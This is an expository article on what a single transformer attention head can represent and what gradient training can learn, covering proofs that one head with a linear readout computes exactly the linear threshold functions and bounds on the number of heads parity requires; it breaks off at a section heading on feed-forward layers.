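# Expressivity versus learnability for single-head attention: what one head can represent and what gradient training can find

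## What a single attention head computes, and what it means to represent or to learn a function

An attention head is the basic unit of the transformer, the neural network architecture behind most current language models. It turns each token of an input sequence into a vector and outputs a weighted average of those vectors, with weights that come from learned scores. A head's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its parameters. Its learnability concerns which of those functions a training procedure finds from examples.

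The standard example of a gap between representing and learning a function is parity, which equals 1 when a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that transformers can represent parity once they include layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector to a standard spread), but that in practice training fails to find it.

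Language models stack many heads in many layers, which makes exact statements about them hard to prove. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, therefore isolate one attention layer, so that depth and other components don't affect the head count. Single heads also matter to interpretability research, which tries to explain trained networks by what their parts do. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, started from an interpretability finding about a small transformer trained on modular addition. A linear readout recovered parity only weakly from any one head, but almost perfectly from all the heads together. This led them to ask whether the structure of a single head limits what it can compute.

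### The output of one head

Let the input be a string $x$ of $n$ bits, $x_1$ to $x_n$, followed by a fixed extra token, the query token, at whose position the model gives its answer. Each position $j$ carries a vector $u_j(x)$, the sum of one vector for the bit found there and one for the position itself. The query token's vector $u_q$ is the same for every input. The head has three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ (for "query", "key" and "value"). It first gives every position a score, then converts the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, and finally takes the average:

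$$s_j(x)=\langle W_K u_j(x),\,W_Q u_q\rangle,\qquad a_j(x)=\frac{e^{s_j(x)}}{\sum_l e^{s_l(x)}},\qquad h(x)=\sum_j a_j(x)\,W_V u_j(x).$$

Both sums run over the $n$ input positions and the query token. The weights $a_j$ are positive and sum to one. Viswanathan and colleagues also multiply the result by an output matrix and add $u_q$. For a single head, neither step changes which functions the head can represent, because the output matrix can be merged into $W_V$ and the constant vector $u_q$ only shifts the threshold applied afterwards.

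Since $u_q$ never changes, the score at position $j$ depends on the input only through the bit $x_j$. A bit can therefore affect the output through the vector it contributes and through the weight that this vector receives. Analyses of training often remove the effect on the weight. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) computes the scores from the position vectors alone, and *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the query and key matrices with a table of learned scores. In both models the attention weights are the same for every input. To prove an impossibility result, Rajaraman and colleagues instead allow an arbitrary vector for every pair of bit and position, so that the result holds for any embedding.

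In a three-bit example with $x = 101$, each position's value is its bit, and the query token is masked out so that it has no weight in the average. If all three scores are 0, each exponential is 1, each attention weight is 1/3, and the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. If the first score is instead $\ln 2$, its exponential is 2, the weights become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the output rises to 3/4. The second and third weights fall because the weights must sum to 1.

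### Two readouts and four functions

A readout then turns $h(x)$ into a 0 or a 1. A linear threshold readout outputs 1 exactly when $\langle w, h(x)\rangle > \tau$, for some vector $w$ and number $\tau$. Rajaraman and colleagues instead compute two output scores and pick the larger, and they prove that this can represent the same functions as the threshold for any number of heads.

The other variant puts a feed-forward layer between the head and the threshold. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) uses a layer that computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$, where $z$ is the head's output plus the vector already at that position, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. This layer need not be trained. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024), a single softmax head feeds a layer that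 applies a fixed function from the interval [−1, 1] to itself. A threshold alone splits the range of possible head outputs at one point, whereas a feed-forward layer's output can rise, fall and rise again across that range.

The test functions depend on a hidden set of $k$ positions, called the support. For example, if $n = 8$ and $k = 3$, the support could be positions 2, 5 and 7.

| Function | Answers 1 when | Example string | Bits at 2, 5, 7 | Answer |
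|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all $k$ bits are 1 | 01001010 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| OR | at least one of the $k$ bits is 1 | 10110101 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Majority | more than half of the $k$ bits are 1 | 01001000 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Parity | an odd number of the $k$ bits are 1 | 11110111 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

Applying the same rule to all eight bits would give the opposite answer on each of these strings. A function is sparse when $k$ is much smaller than $n$, and parity on two bits is called XOR. Many authors code the bits as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, which makes parity the product of the relevant bits. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) compare sparse parity to a light bulb controlled by $k$ out of $n$ switches, where flipping any one of the $k$ toggles the light whatever the position of the others.

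The uniform head from the three-bit example can compute some of these functions but not parity. Its output is the number of ones divided by three, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A threshold of 5/6 gives AND, 1/2 gives majority and 1/6 gives OR. Parity is 1 when the output is 1/3 or 1, and 0 when the output is 0 or 2/3, so no single threshold computes it. Other attention weights do not help, because one head with a linear threshold readout computes exactly the linear threshold functions (those that compare a weighted sum of the bits with a fixed number), and parity is not one of them.

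Kozachinskiy and colleagues use the same uniform average for majority on $n$ bits, subtracting $1/2 + 1/(2n)$ and answering 1 if the result is positive. For odd $n$ this is slightly too much to subtract. For example, the input 101 has a majority of 1s but gives 2/3 − 1/2 − 1/6 = 0, which is not positive. Subtracting $1/2 + 1/(4n)$ works for every $n$, so their claim still holds.

When the support is only part of the string, the head must give high scores to the relevant positions and low scores to the rest. Softmax weights are never zero, so the irrelevant bits always contribute a little, but their contribution is easy to limit. With $n = 100$, $k = 3$ and a score advantage of 10 for the three relevant positions, the other 97 together get about 0.15 per cent of the weight.

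### What "representable" requires

Viswanathan and colleagues call a function $f$ exactly representable if a single choice of model weights, vector $w$ and threshold $\tau$ ensures that, for every one of the $2^n$ strings, $f(x) = 1$ exactly when $\langle w, h(x)\rangle > \tau$. The definition doesn't limit the dimension of the vectors or the size or precision of the numbers, so a proof that a function is not representable is a strong result. A proof that it is representable is weaker than it may look, because the weights it gives may be ones that no training run would reach.

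The definition also takes the support as given. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 positions out of 100, and each choice needs its own scores. Representability only requires that suitable scores exist for each choice, while training has to find the right ones from data.

Kövér and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring one set of weights to work for strings of every length and the model's output to stay at least a fixed distance from zero. Under this standard, a transformer with the usual small stabilising constant in layer normalisation fails on every non-constant function once the strings are long enough. This is consistent with the uniform head for majority. Flipping one bit moves a uniform average by only $1/n$, so a fixed $w$ cannot keep the margin as $n$ grows, but for any given $n$ a large enough $w$ can. Whether majority is representable therefore depends on whether the length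 is fixed in advance.

### What "learnable" leaves open

Han and Ghoshdastidar formally define what it means to represent a function and to learn one in the first version of their paper, titled *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*. For learning, their theorem requires that gradient descent bring the expected loss (the average penalty for wrong outputs) below any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$ after enough steps. This is a good model for a definition, but a claim that a function is learnable is definite only if it also specifies the input distribution, the starting weights, the optimiser, the training budget, and the meaning of success, since changing any of these can change whether the function counts as learnable.

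XOR shows how the input distribution can affect learning. With bits coded as ±1, the label is $y = x_1x_2$, so $y x_1 = x_2$ because $x_1^2 = 1$. The average of $y x_1$, the single-bit correlation, is therefore the average of $x_2$. With fair coin flips it is zero, and the first bit on its own carries no information about the label. If each bit is +1 in 60 per cent of cases, the correlation is 0.2, and the first bit alone gives the gradient a signal. Han and Ghoshdastidar note that Daniely and Malach's earlier proof of parity learning for feed-forward networks relied on a slightly biased distribution of this kind, whereas their own results hold for uniform inputs.

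*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows a stark effect of the starting weights. It studies feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no attention. The target is the parity of all $n$ bits, so training doesn't have to find which bits matter. If the initial weights are random signs, +1 or −1, noisy gradient descent reaches perfect accuracy in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. With Gaussian initial weights and everything else unchanged, the network does no better than random guessing after polynomially many steps.

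Kövér and colleagues define learnability using only a transformer's initial weights. They call a function unlearnable if a transformer with randomly drawn weights almost surely fails to compute it on all sufficiently long strings. By this definition, the function FIRST, which returns the first bit, is unlearnable. Yet in their experiments, transformers reliably learn FIRST at moderate lengths. Both results are correct, but a reader who sees the theorem without its definition will expect the experiments to fail.

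Whether a function is hard to learn depends just as much on the optimiser. Each example of a parity function gives a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns indicate which positions belong to the support, and somewhat more than $n$ random examples normally determine the solution. Abbe and colleagues point out that Gaussian elimination solves these equations easily. Gradient descent with limited precision, however, is subject to statistical query bounds, which limit any learner that uses only noisy averages over the data.

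Edelman and colleagues name four resources that determine whether gradient training on sparse parity succeeds: the number of parameters, the number of steps, the precision of the gradients, and the acceptable probability of success. The amount of data affects precision, since estimating the gradient to within $\tau$ takes roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples, or on the order of 10,000 for a precision of 0.01. The resources can substitute for one another, so a larger network may make up for a smaller dataset. The first version of Han and Ghoshdastidar's paper proves convergence without a polynomial limit on the number of steps. The guaranteed progress per step shrinks in proportion to $1/2^n$, so the number of steps the proof allows grows exponentially with the input length $n$. The proof therefore doesn't establish learning under a definition that requires a polynomial number of steps.

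Finally, success can mean predicting the label or identifying the support. Hu and colleagues stress that their AND and OR results concern the support, and contrast them with Kim and Suzuki's work on parity, which aims to predict the output. The first version of Han and Ghoshdastidar's paper deals only with prediction. They observed high attention scores on the relevant bits but left recovery of the support as an open question.

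For parity on uniform inputs, the distinction between predicting accurately and identifying the support hardly matters. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a predictor that is right more than three quarters of the time is compatible with only one support. Edelman and colleagues can therefore treat learning a perfect classifier and identifying the support as equivalent. For AND, the distinction matters a great deal. With $k = 20$ relevant bits, AND equals 1 on fewer than one in a million uniform strings, so a model that always answers 0 is almost never wrong but contains no information about the support. Conversely, a head that spreads its weight evenly over the correct $k$ positions has found the support of a parity but still cannot compute the label with a linear threshold readout.

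### Exact averages and finite samples

The population loss is the exact average loss over the whole input distribution, which for uniform inputs means all $2^n$ strings. A computer can calculate it at $n = 20$, where there are about a million strings, but at $n = 100$ it serves only as a tool for proofs. Real training minimises the empirical loss, which is the average over $N$ examples.

Han and Ghoshdastidar's revised theorem is of the first kind. It shows that, with high probability over the initial weights, two heads with a fixed output rule learn XOR on a hidden pair of bits in one gradient step on the exact average. A positive result on the exact average does not by itself establish how many examples $N$ are enough, and they prove a separate bound for that.

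Exact gradients raise another difficulty because a computer with unlimited precision could in principle exploit a signal as small as $2^{-n}$. Abbe and colleagues prevent this by adding random noise of a stated size to every update, whether they use the exact average gradient or batches of fresh examples. With finite data, it also matters whether each step uses new examples or reuses a stored set. A network trained repeatedly on the same $N$ examples can fit them and still fail on other strings. In some of Edelman and colleagues' training curves for a fixed dataset, the error on new strings falls only long after the training error does.

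### Why Boolean functions serve as test cases

Boolean functions make both limits precise. They have finitely many inputs, so a head represents a function if it satisfies a finite list of inequalities. For sparse parity, about $k \log n$ examples are enough in principle to determine the support, but the known methods that tolerate label noise need far more computation. Edelman and colleagues describe sparse parity as a clean test of feature learning because no group of fewer than $k$ bits carries any information about the label. Majority, AND and OR are useful for comparison because single bits do correlate with the label, although for AND and OR on uniform inputs these correlations become tiny as $k$ grows.

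Natural text has a large vocabulary and strong dependencies between neighbouring tokens, whereas the test inputs are mostly independent fair bits with noiseless labels. Many of the theorems describe what happens as $n$ goes to infinity, and the case of FIRST shows how little we can infer from this about moderate lengths. There is some evidence that lessons carry over to real data. Edelman and colleagues found that two changes that helped on sparse parity, wider networks and sparse initial weights, also improved performance on 16 real classification tasks on tabular data. Some of the networks outperformed tuned random forests, a strong conventional method for such data. Those networks had no attention heads, so the experiment supports sparse parity as a test case for feed-forward networks more than for attention.

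## One head with a linear readout computes exactly the linear threshold functions

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that one head with a linear threshold readout represents exactly the linear threshold functions. They show that the number the readout compares with its threshold is always a ratio of two linear expressions in the bits, so the comparison amounts to a linear test. They also show how to build a head for any linear test.

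### The head's output as a ratio

The readout compares $g(x)=\langle w,h(x)\rangle$ with $\tau$. This $g(x)$ is a weighted average of one number from each position, so it depends on each position only through that position's exponentiated score and the number it contributes.

Both depend only on the bit at that position. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 adds the same vector at every position, and the score is linear in the position's vector. A 1 therefore shifts every score by the same amount, which multiplies every exponentiated score by the same positive factor $\alpha$. If a 0 at position $j$ has exponentiated score $r_j$, then

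$$e^{s_j(x)}=r_j\,\alpha^{x_j},\qquad \langle w,W_Vu_j(x)\rangle=m_j+\beta x_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the number that a 0 contributes at position $j$ and $\beta$ is the change when the bit becomes 1.

An exponential is not a linear function, but on bits it coincides with one: $\alpha^{x_j}$ equals $1+(\alpha-1)x_j$ both when $x_j=0$ and when $x_j=1$. Since $x_j^2=x_j$, the product of score and contribution is linear in the bit too:

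$$r_j\alpha^{x_j}(m_j+\beta x_j)=r_jm_j+r_j\big((\alpha-1)m_j+\alpha\beta\big)x_j.$$

The query token adds a constant to both sums. Altogether,

$$g(x)=\frac{b+\sum_j A_jx_j}{d+\sum_j C_jx_j},$$

with $A_j=r_j((\alpha-1)m_j+\alpha\beta)$ and $C_j=r_j(\alpha-1)$. Viswanathan and colleagues call this the linear-fractional form. The denominator is a sum of exponentials and so is always positive, which means that multiplying by it never reverses an inequality. The condition $g(x)>\tau$ is therefore the same as

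$$(b-\tau d)+\sum_j(A_j-\tau C_j)\,x_j>0,$$

and this is a linear threshold function.

Suppose the input is two bits. Each 1 has value 1 and exponentiated score $\alpha=3$, while zeros and the query token have value 0 and exponentiated score 1. With $c$ ones, the output is $3c/(3+2c)$, which is 0, 3/5 and 6/7 for $c=0,1,2$. The output is not linear in $c$, but it exceeds the threshold 0.7 exactly when $1.6c>2.1$. This linear test holds only for $c=2$, so the head computes AND.

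### A head for every linear threshold function

The head cannot produce some ratios because every position shares the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The $C_j$ all have the sign of $\alpha-1$. If $\alpha=1$, so that the attention weights ignore the bits, every $A_j$ has the sign of $\beta$, and the head can compute only threshold functions whose weights all have the same sign. These include majority, AND and OR but not "$x_1$ and not $x_2$". Letting the attention weights depend on the bits removes this same-sign restriction.

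Suppose the target function is 1 exactly when $\theta_0+\sum_j\theta_jx_j>0$. Viswanathan and colleagues' construction, rescaled by a common factor, gives every 0 and the query token an exponentiated score of 1, and every 1 an exponentiated score of $n+2$. Position $j$ contributes $\theta_j$ whether its bit is 0 or 1, and the query token contributes $(n+1)\theta_0-\sum_j\theta_j$. The output is then

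$$g(x)=\frac{\theta_0+\sum_j\theta_jx_j}{1+\sum_jx_j},$$

which has the right sign on every string. In this head a bit affects the output only through the weight that its position receives.

We can represent "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" with $\theta_0=-1/2$, $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=-1$. Ones have exponentiated score 4, and the query token contributes −3/2. On the input 10 the average is $(4\cdot1-1\cdot1-3/2)/6=1/4$. On 00, 01 and 11 it is −1/2, −3/4 and −1/6, so only 10 gives a positive output.

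### Majority, AND and OR

The earlier three-bit example computed majority by masking out the query token, attending uniformly to the bits and testing whether their average was above 1/2. Without the mask, softmax always gives the query token some weight, but the majority test still works if that token contributes 1/2, because it then pulls the average towards 1/2 without moving it across. With uniform attention over all four tokens, the average is 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8 for zero, one, two or three ones, so thresholds of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 give OR, majority and AND. For $n$ bits, the thresholds are $1/(n+1)$, $1/2$ and $n/(n+1)$.

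The uniform head for majority is older than the theorem. In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) set all query and key weights to zero, which makes every score equal. Their head averages vectors that encode each 0 as (1, 0) and each 1 as (0, 1), so it outputs the fractions of zeros and ones, and a linear classifier checks which is larger. They credit Pérez and colleagues with a 2019 construction that needed more than one uniform head.

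Merrill and colleagues wanted to show how much averaging adds to what transformers can recognise. Earlier theory had studied hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on one position. Such transformers recognise only languages in AC⁰, the class that circuits of AND and OR gates can decide with fixed depth and polynomial size. Majority lies outside AC⁰, but one head that spreads its weight evenly can compute it. *What transformers learn when they solve majority* reports experiments in which gradient training solved the task but never arrived at uniform attention.

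Uniform attention leaves little room for error on long inputs because one more 1 moves the average by only about $1/n$. A head can compute OR with a much larger margin by giving ones a higher score than zeros. Karthik Viswanathan's post *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR* (April 2026) introduces OR this way. With a score of 10 for ones and 0 for everything else, a single 1 among 100 bits takes more than 99 per cent of the weight, which raises the output from 0 to 0.995. AND works the same way with the high score on zeros.

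This does not help with majority. If a 1 has $\alpha$ times the exponentiated score of a 0, changing a 0 to a 1 near the balance point moves the average by about $4\alpha/(n(\alpha+1)^2)$. This is largest, at $1/n$, when $\alpha=1$. Uniform attention is therefore the best choice for majority among heads that treat all positions alike.

A moderate score advantage for the relevant positions is enough to compute all three functions on a hidden support. If the $k$ relevant positions have a score of $S$ and the others a score of 0, one relevant 1 adds $e^S$ to the weighted sum, while the irrelevant bits together add at most $n-k$. When $e^S>n-k$, the irrelevant bits cannot change the answer for any of the three functions. For $n=100$ and $k=3$, any $S$ above 4.58 works. The table gives the outputs for $S=5$, with the query token at score 0 and contribution 1/2.

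| Function on 3 hidden bits of 100 | Lowest output when the answer is 1 | Highest output when the answer is 0 | A threshold that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Majority | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| OR | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The required score grows only logarithmically in $n$, so representing these functions doesn't require extreme weights. Hu and colleagues also show that a single softmax head can represent AND and OR when the support is a fixed fraction of the input.

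### Why one head cannot compute XOR

Suppose a linear test did compute XOR of two bits. The expression $\theta_0+\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ would have to be positive on 01 and 10 and at most zero on 00 and 11:

$$\theta_0+\theta_2>0,\qquad \theta_0+\theta_1>0,\qquad -\theta_0\ge 0,\qquad -\theta_0-\theta_1-\theta_2\ge 0.$$

The four left-hand sides add up to 0, but the inequalities require a sum greater than 0. No choice of numbers satisfies all the inequalities, so no single head with a linear readout computes XOR.

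Viswanathan's April post contains this argument in its original form, applied to the head's output multiplied by its denominator. The argument also has a geometric version, which Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, describe for a model without position vectors. In that model, the inputs 01 and 10 produce the same output vector, which lies on the line segment between the outputs for 00 and 11. With position vectors, 01 and 10 can produce different outputs, but the segment joining them still crosses the segment joining the outputs for 00 and 11. Because the segments cross, a flat boundary cannot separate the two pairs. Hsu and Xu stress that adding dimensions or numerical precision does not change this.

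XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false, and the uniform head gives OR at one threshold and AND at another. But the readout has only one threshold, so it cannot combine the two results. Adding a second head is enough to compute XOR on two bits.

One head also cannot compute any function that reduces to XOR on two bits once the others are fixed. Parity on two or more relevant bits is one example. Another is "exactly two of the three bits are 1", which becomes XOR of the first two bits when the third is fixed at 1. This function differs from majority only on the string 111. Of the 16 functions of two bits, one head can compute all but XOR and its negation. Of the 65,536 functions of four bits, only 1,882 are linear threshold functions.

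Viswanathan and colleagues offer the result as a structural reason why individual heads in the modular-addition transformer carried parity only weakly. The theorem does not apply as stated, because that model's tokens were numbers rather than bits. The four-inequality argument still applies, because each term in the numerator and denominator depends on one token. It rules out any target that shows the XOR pattern on some pair of values for the first number and some pair for the second.

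### What the theorem assumes

The most delicate assumption is that the query token is fixed. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, reads the answer at the last input bit, so the query depends on that bit and both the numerator and the denominator can contain products of two bits. In that model one head can compute XOR. Suppose the first position contributes +1 and the second −1. The second position has a score of 0, and the first has a score of +1 when the bits differ and −1 when they agree, which is possible because the score is a product of two factors, one set by each bit. The output is then +0.46 on 01 and 10 and −0.46 on 00 and 11.

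Hsu and Xu mention a similar case, a selection task that one head cannot solve at a fixed query token but can solve if the model may answer at another token's position. Statements about what one attention head can compute are therefore incomplete unless they specify where the model gives its answer.

The theorem also assumes that the head's output passes through only a linear map before the threshold. A construction by Merrill and colleagues shows that the theorem fails without this assumption. Let a 1 at position $j$ contribute the reciprocal of the $j$-th prime, and let a 0 contribute nothing. The uniform average then differs for every string, so an unrestricted function applied to that average could compute any Boolean function.

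Unlimited width, by contrast, adds little. The construction for an arbitrary linear threshold function needs only four dimensions: one marks the query token, one carries the scores, one carries the contributions and one receives the output. Rajaraman and colleagues prove more generally that any function some number of heads can compute can also be computed with bounded dimension and precision. For one head, their more general embedding adds no functions, because each term still depends on a single bit.

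Without position vectors, as in Hsu and Xu's model, a head's output depends only on the number of ones. The head can then test whether that number is above or below some value, but it cannot pick out a hidden support.

Before Viswanathan and colleagues published their theorem in October 2026, Kozachinskiy and colleagues had derived the ratio with the last input bit held fixed, and Rajaraman and colleagues had used the same form. Viswanathan and colleagues added an exact description of which ratios a head can produce, and with it the converse.

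OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol found the proofs. The authors specified the attention model and the question, turned off web search and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to try several different approaches. The published record covers a run that repeated results from an earlier one and took about nine and a half hours without human input. GPT-5.6 Sol then took 22 minutes to write the core results in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. People reorganised the Lean code and confirmed that its statements matched the intended claims. Lean guarantees that the theorem follows from the definitions, but people still have to judge whether the definitions describe attention well. Readers can also check the algebra for the one-head result by hand.

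### What this implies for learning

Linear threshold functions are among the easiest functions to learn. Each labelled string gives a linear inequality in the unknowns $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_n$, and linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time if one exists. For noiseless labels, a number of examples roughly proportional to $n/\varepsilon$ is enough to bring the error below $\varepsilon$, whatever the input distribution.

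Even the perceptron algorithm of the 1950s is fast on the test functions. It processes examples one at a time and, after each mistake, adds the example to its weights or subtracts it. With bits coded as ±1, the standard bound on its total number of mistakes is $nk$ for majority on an odd number $k$ of hidden positions, or 300 for $n=100$ and $k=3$. For AND and OR on three hidden bits, the same kind of bound gives about 700. The algorithm does not need to be given the hidden positions in advance.

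If a single head fails to learn majority, AND or OR, the cause must therefore be in its setup or training, not in its capacity or the difficulty of the problem. The initial weights, the optimiser, the number of examples or steps, or the shape of the loss as a function of the head's parameters could be responsible. Logistic regression computes the same functions by fitting a linear threshold directly to the bits, but its loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In a head, the scores affect both the numerator and the denominator, and the loss is generally not convex.

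A single head with a fixed query token and a linear readout cannot represent parity on two or more bits, so its failure to learn parity is not evidence about gradient descent. An experiment on learning parity needs an architecture that can represent it, which means more heads or a nonlinear readout.

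## What parity costs in heads or in feed-forward width

An attention layer with $H$ heads applies all of them to the same input and adds their outputs before the readout. Rajaraman and colleagues proved in September 2026 that, with a linear threshold readout, $H$ heads can compute the parity of $H$ bits, but no choice of weights lets them compute the parity of $H+1$ bits. Larger vectors or more precise numbers do not raise this limit. A feed-forward layer with about one unit per relevant bit can replace the extra heads.

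### Why H heads fail on H + 1 bits

The proof extends the four-inequality argument for XOR. Each head adds a ratio $N_h(x)/D_h(x)$ to the score, and both parts of the ratio are sums of terms that depend on at most one bit each. The readout answers 1 when the sum of the ratios exceeds $\tau$. All the denominators are positive, so multiplying by their product keeps the sign and gives

$$F(x)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}N_h(x)\prod_{g\neq h}D_g(x)-\tau\prod_{h=1}^{H}D_h(x),$$

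which must be positive when the answer is 1 and at most zero when it is 0. If we multiply out $F$, every term is a product of $H$ factors, one from each head. Such a term depends on at most $H$ bits, so it ignores at least one of the $H+1$ bits.

We now sum $F$ over all strings, with a plus sign for strings that have an odd number of ones and a minus sign for the rest. Each term ignores some bit, so we can pair the strings that differ only in that bit. The term has the same value on both strings in a pair, but the signs are opposite, so each pair contributes zero. The signed sum of every term is therefore zero, and so is the signed sum of $F$. But if the heads computed parity, $F$ would be positive on every odd string and at most zero on every even string, so the signed sum would be positive. Therefore $H$ heads cannot compute parity.

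With two heads and three bits, for example, one term might combine the first head's factor for position 1 with the second head's factor for position 3. This term has the same value on 101 and 111, which have opposite signs in the sum, so the two contributions cancel. With three heads, a term can involve all three positions and need not cancel.

The only property of the vectors the proof uses is that each depends on a single bit, so Rajaraman and colleagues also apply it to other tasks. In one, the model must output one of two given tokens, depending on the parity of $k$ selector bits. The order of the two tokens acts as an extra bit, and the task takes exactly $k+1$ heads.

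### XOR with two heads

For two bits, let $c$ be the number of ones. The construction by Rajaraman and colleagues gives the sum

$$\frac{c+4.75}{c+1}-\frac{8.75}{c+2}.$$

In the first head, a 0 has an exponentiated score of 1/2 and a 1 has 3/2, so the denominator is $(2-c)/2+3c/2=c+1$. A 0 has value 4.75 and a 1 has value 2.25, so the numerator is $c+4.75$. In the second head, a 0 has an exponentiated score of 1 and value −4.375, and a 1 has an exponentiated score of 2 and value −2.1875. The denominator is therefore $c+2$, and the numerator is −8.75 for every $c$.

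| Number of ones | First head | Second head | Sum | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.750 | −4.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.875 | −2.917 | −0.042 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.250 | −2.188 | 0.063 | 0 |

As ones are added, the first head's output only falls and the second head's only rises, but they change at different rates, so their sum changes sign twice. The readout is 1 when the sum is negative. The table leaves out the query token, but none of the three sums is zero, so a small enough weight on that token does not change the readout.

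The construction for $H$ bits starts from the polynomial $(c-\tfrac12)(c-\tfrac32)\cdots(c-H+\tfrac12)$, which changes sign between each count $c$ and the next. Dividing it by $(c+1)(c+2)\cdots(c+H)$ does not change the signs. A partial-fraction decomposition then splits the quotient into $H$ ratios, and each head computes one of them.

For longer strings the ratios cancel almost completely. With ten bits, the sum at $c=7$ is only about $3\times10^{-8}$ from zero, while a single head contributes as much as 750,000. Standard 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, too few for this calculation. Rajaraman and colleagues' general bound on the number of digits needed grows exponentially with the product of the number of heads and the input length.

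XOR has a more robust solution, in which one head computes OR, another computes AND, and the readout subtracts AND from OR. With a large score difference between zeros and ones, the result is close to 0, 1 and 0 for inputs containing no ones, a single one and two ones. This method does not carry over to parity on longer strings, because the output of a head that treats all positions alike can change this sharply only between no ones and a single one, or between a single zero and no zeros.

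### Functions that depend only on the number of ones

The head complexity of a function is the smallest number of heads with which one attention layer and a linear threshold can represent it. For functions that depend only on the number of ones, the head complexity equals the number of times the answer changes as the count goes from 0 to $n$. Viswanathan and colleagues proved this for models with position vectors, and Hsu and Xu proved it concurrently for models without them. Position vectors therefore do not save any heads on these functions.

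| Function of $n$ bits | Answers for counts 0, 1, 2, … with $n=5$ | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All bits equal | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Parity | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 (in general $n$) |

The lower bound again starts from $F$, which is a polynomial of degree at most $H$ in the bits. The function ignores the order of the bits, so averaging $F$ over all reorderings keeps the signs correct. The average is a polynomial of degree at most $H$ in $c$ alone. Whenever the answer changes between two neighbouring counts, this polynomial crosses zero between them. It has at most $H$ zeros, so the answer can change at most $H$ times. Viswanathan and colleagues credit the underlying fact about polynomials to a 1994 paper by James Aspnes and colleagues.

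The construction places a zero between each pair of neighbouring counts where the answer changes, then splits the resulting quotient as before. For "exactly one 1", the zeros are at 1/2 and 3/2, the same as for XOR, so the two ratios in the XOR example work for any $n$. Their sum is 0.1875 at $c=3$ and stays positive for all larger counts.

The rule also holds when the $k$ relevant bits are hidden among $n$. Fixing the irrelevant bits leaves a function of $k$ bits, so at least as many heads are needed as for $k$ bits alone. No extra heads are needed, because low attention scores can make the influence of the irrelevant positions as small as necessary. For example, parity on 3 hidden bits out of 100 takes three heads.

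Hsu and Xu also allow a polynomial readout. They prove that for parity on $n$ bits, the number of heads times the degree of the polynomial must be at least $n$, and that every combination that satisfies this works. Parity on 12 bits is possible with 12 heads and a linear readout, with 4 heads and a cubic readout, or with 1 head and a readout of degree 12.

### Most functions need far more heads

For functions that also depend on which bits are 1, the lowest degree of a polynomial with the right signs is still a lower bound on the number of heads, but it may be too low. Viswanathan and colleagues give a function of ten bits for which a quadratic polynomial has the right signs but two heads are not enough. Coding the bits as ±1 and splitting them into two blocks of five, $s$ and $t$, the function answers 1 when

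$$\Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i t_i\Big)-3\sum_i s_it_i>0.$$

Two heads always give a sum of two products of linear expressions. In such a sum, the coefficients of the 25 products $s_it_j$ form a table of rank at most four, meaning at most four of its rows are linearly independent. Any quadratic polynomial with the right signs for this function needs a table of rank five. The authors asked GPT-5.6 Sol for an example of such a gap. Its first answer used 128 bits, and further requests reduced this to ten.

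Viswanathan and colleagues show that every Boolean function of $n$ bits has head complexity at most $2^n-1$. They weight the bits by 1, 2, 4 and so on, so that every string has a different total, and then fit the function's values to these totals. Rajaraman and colleagues obtain a bound of $2^n$ by using one head for the AND of each subset of bits.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that almost all Boolean functions of $n$ bits need on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads. However large the vectors are, the function that $H$ heads compute depends on only about $4Hn$ numbers, and its value on each string is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $H+1$ in these numbers. A 1968 theorem by Hugh Warren implies that such polynomials can produce at most $2^{CHn^2}$ combinations of signs, for some constant $C$. There are $2^{2^n}$ Boolean functions of $n$ bits, so $Hn^2$ must be at least proportional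 to $2^n$ to cover most of them.

For $n=20$, $2^n/n^2$ is about 2,600, though the true requirement may differ by a constant factor. Parity needs only 20 heads, which is far fewer. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open the problem of identifying a specific, natural family of functions whose head complexity grows exponentially.

### One head and a feed-forward layer

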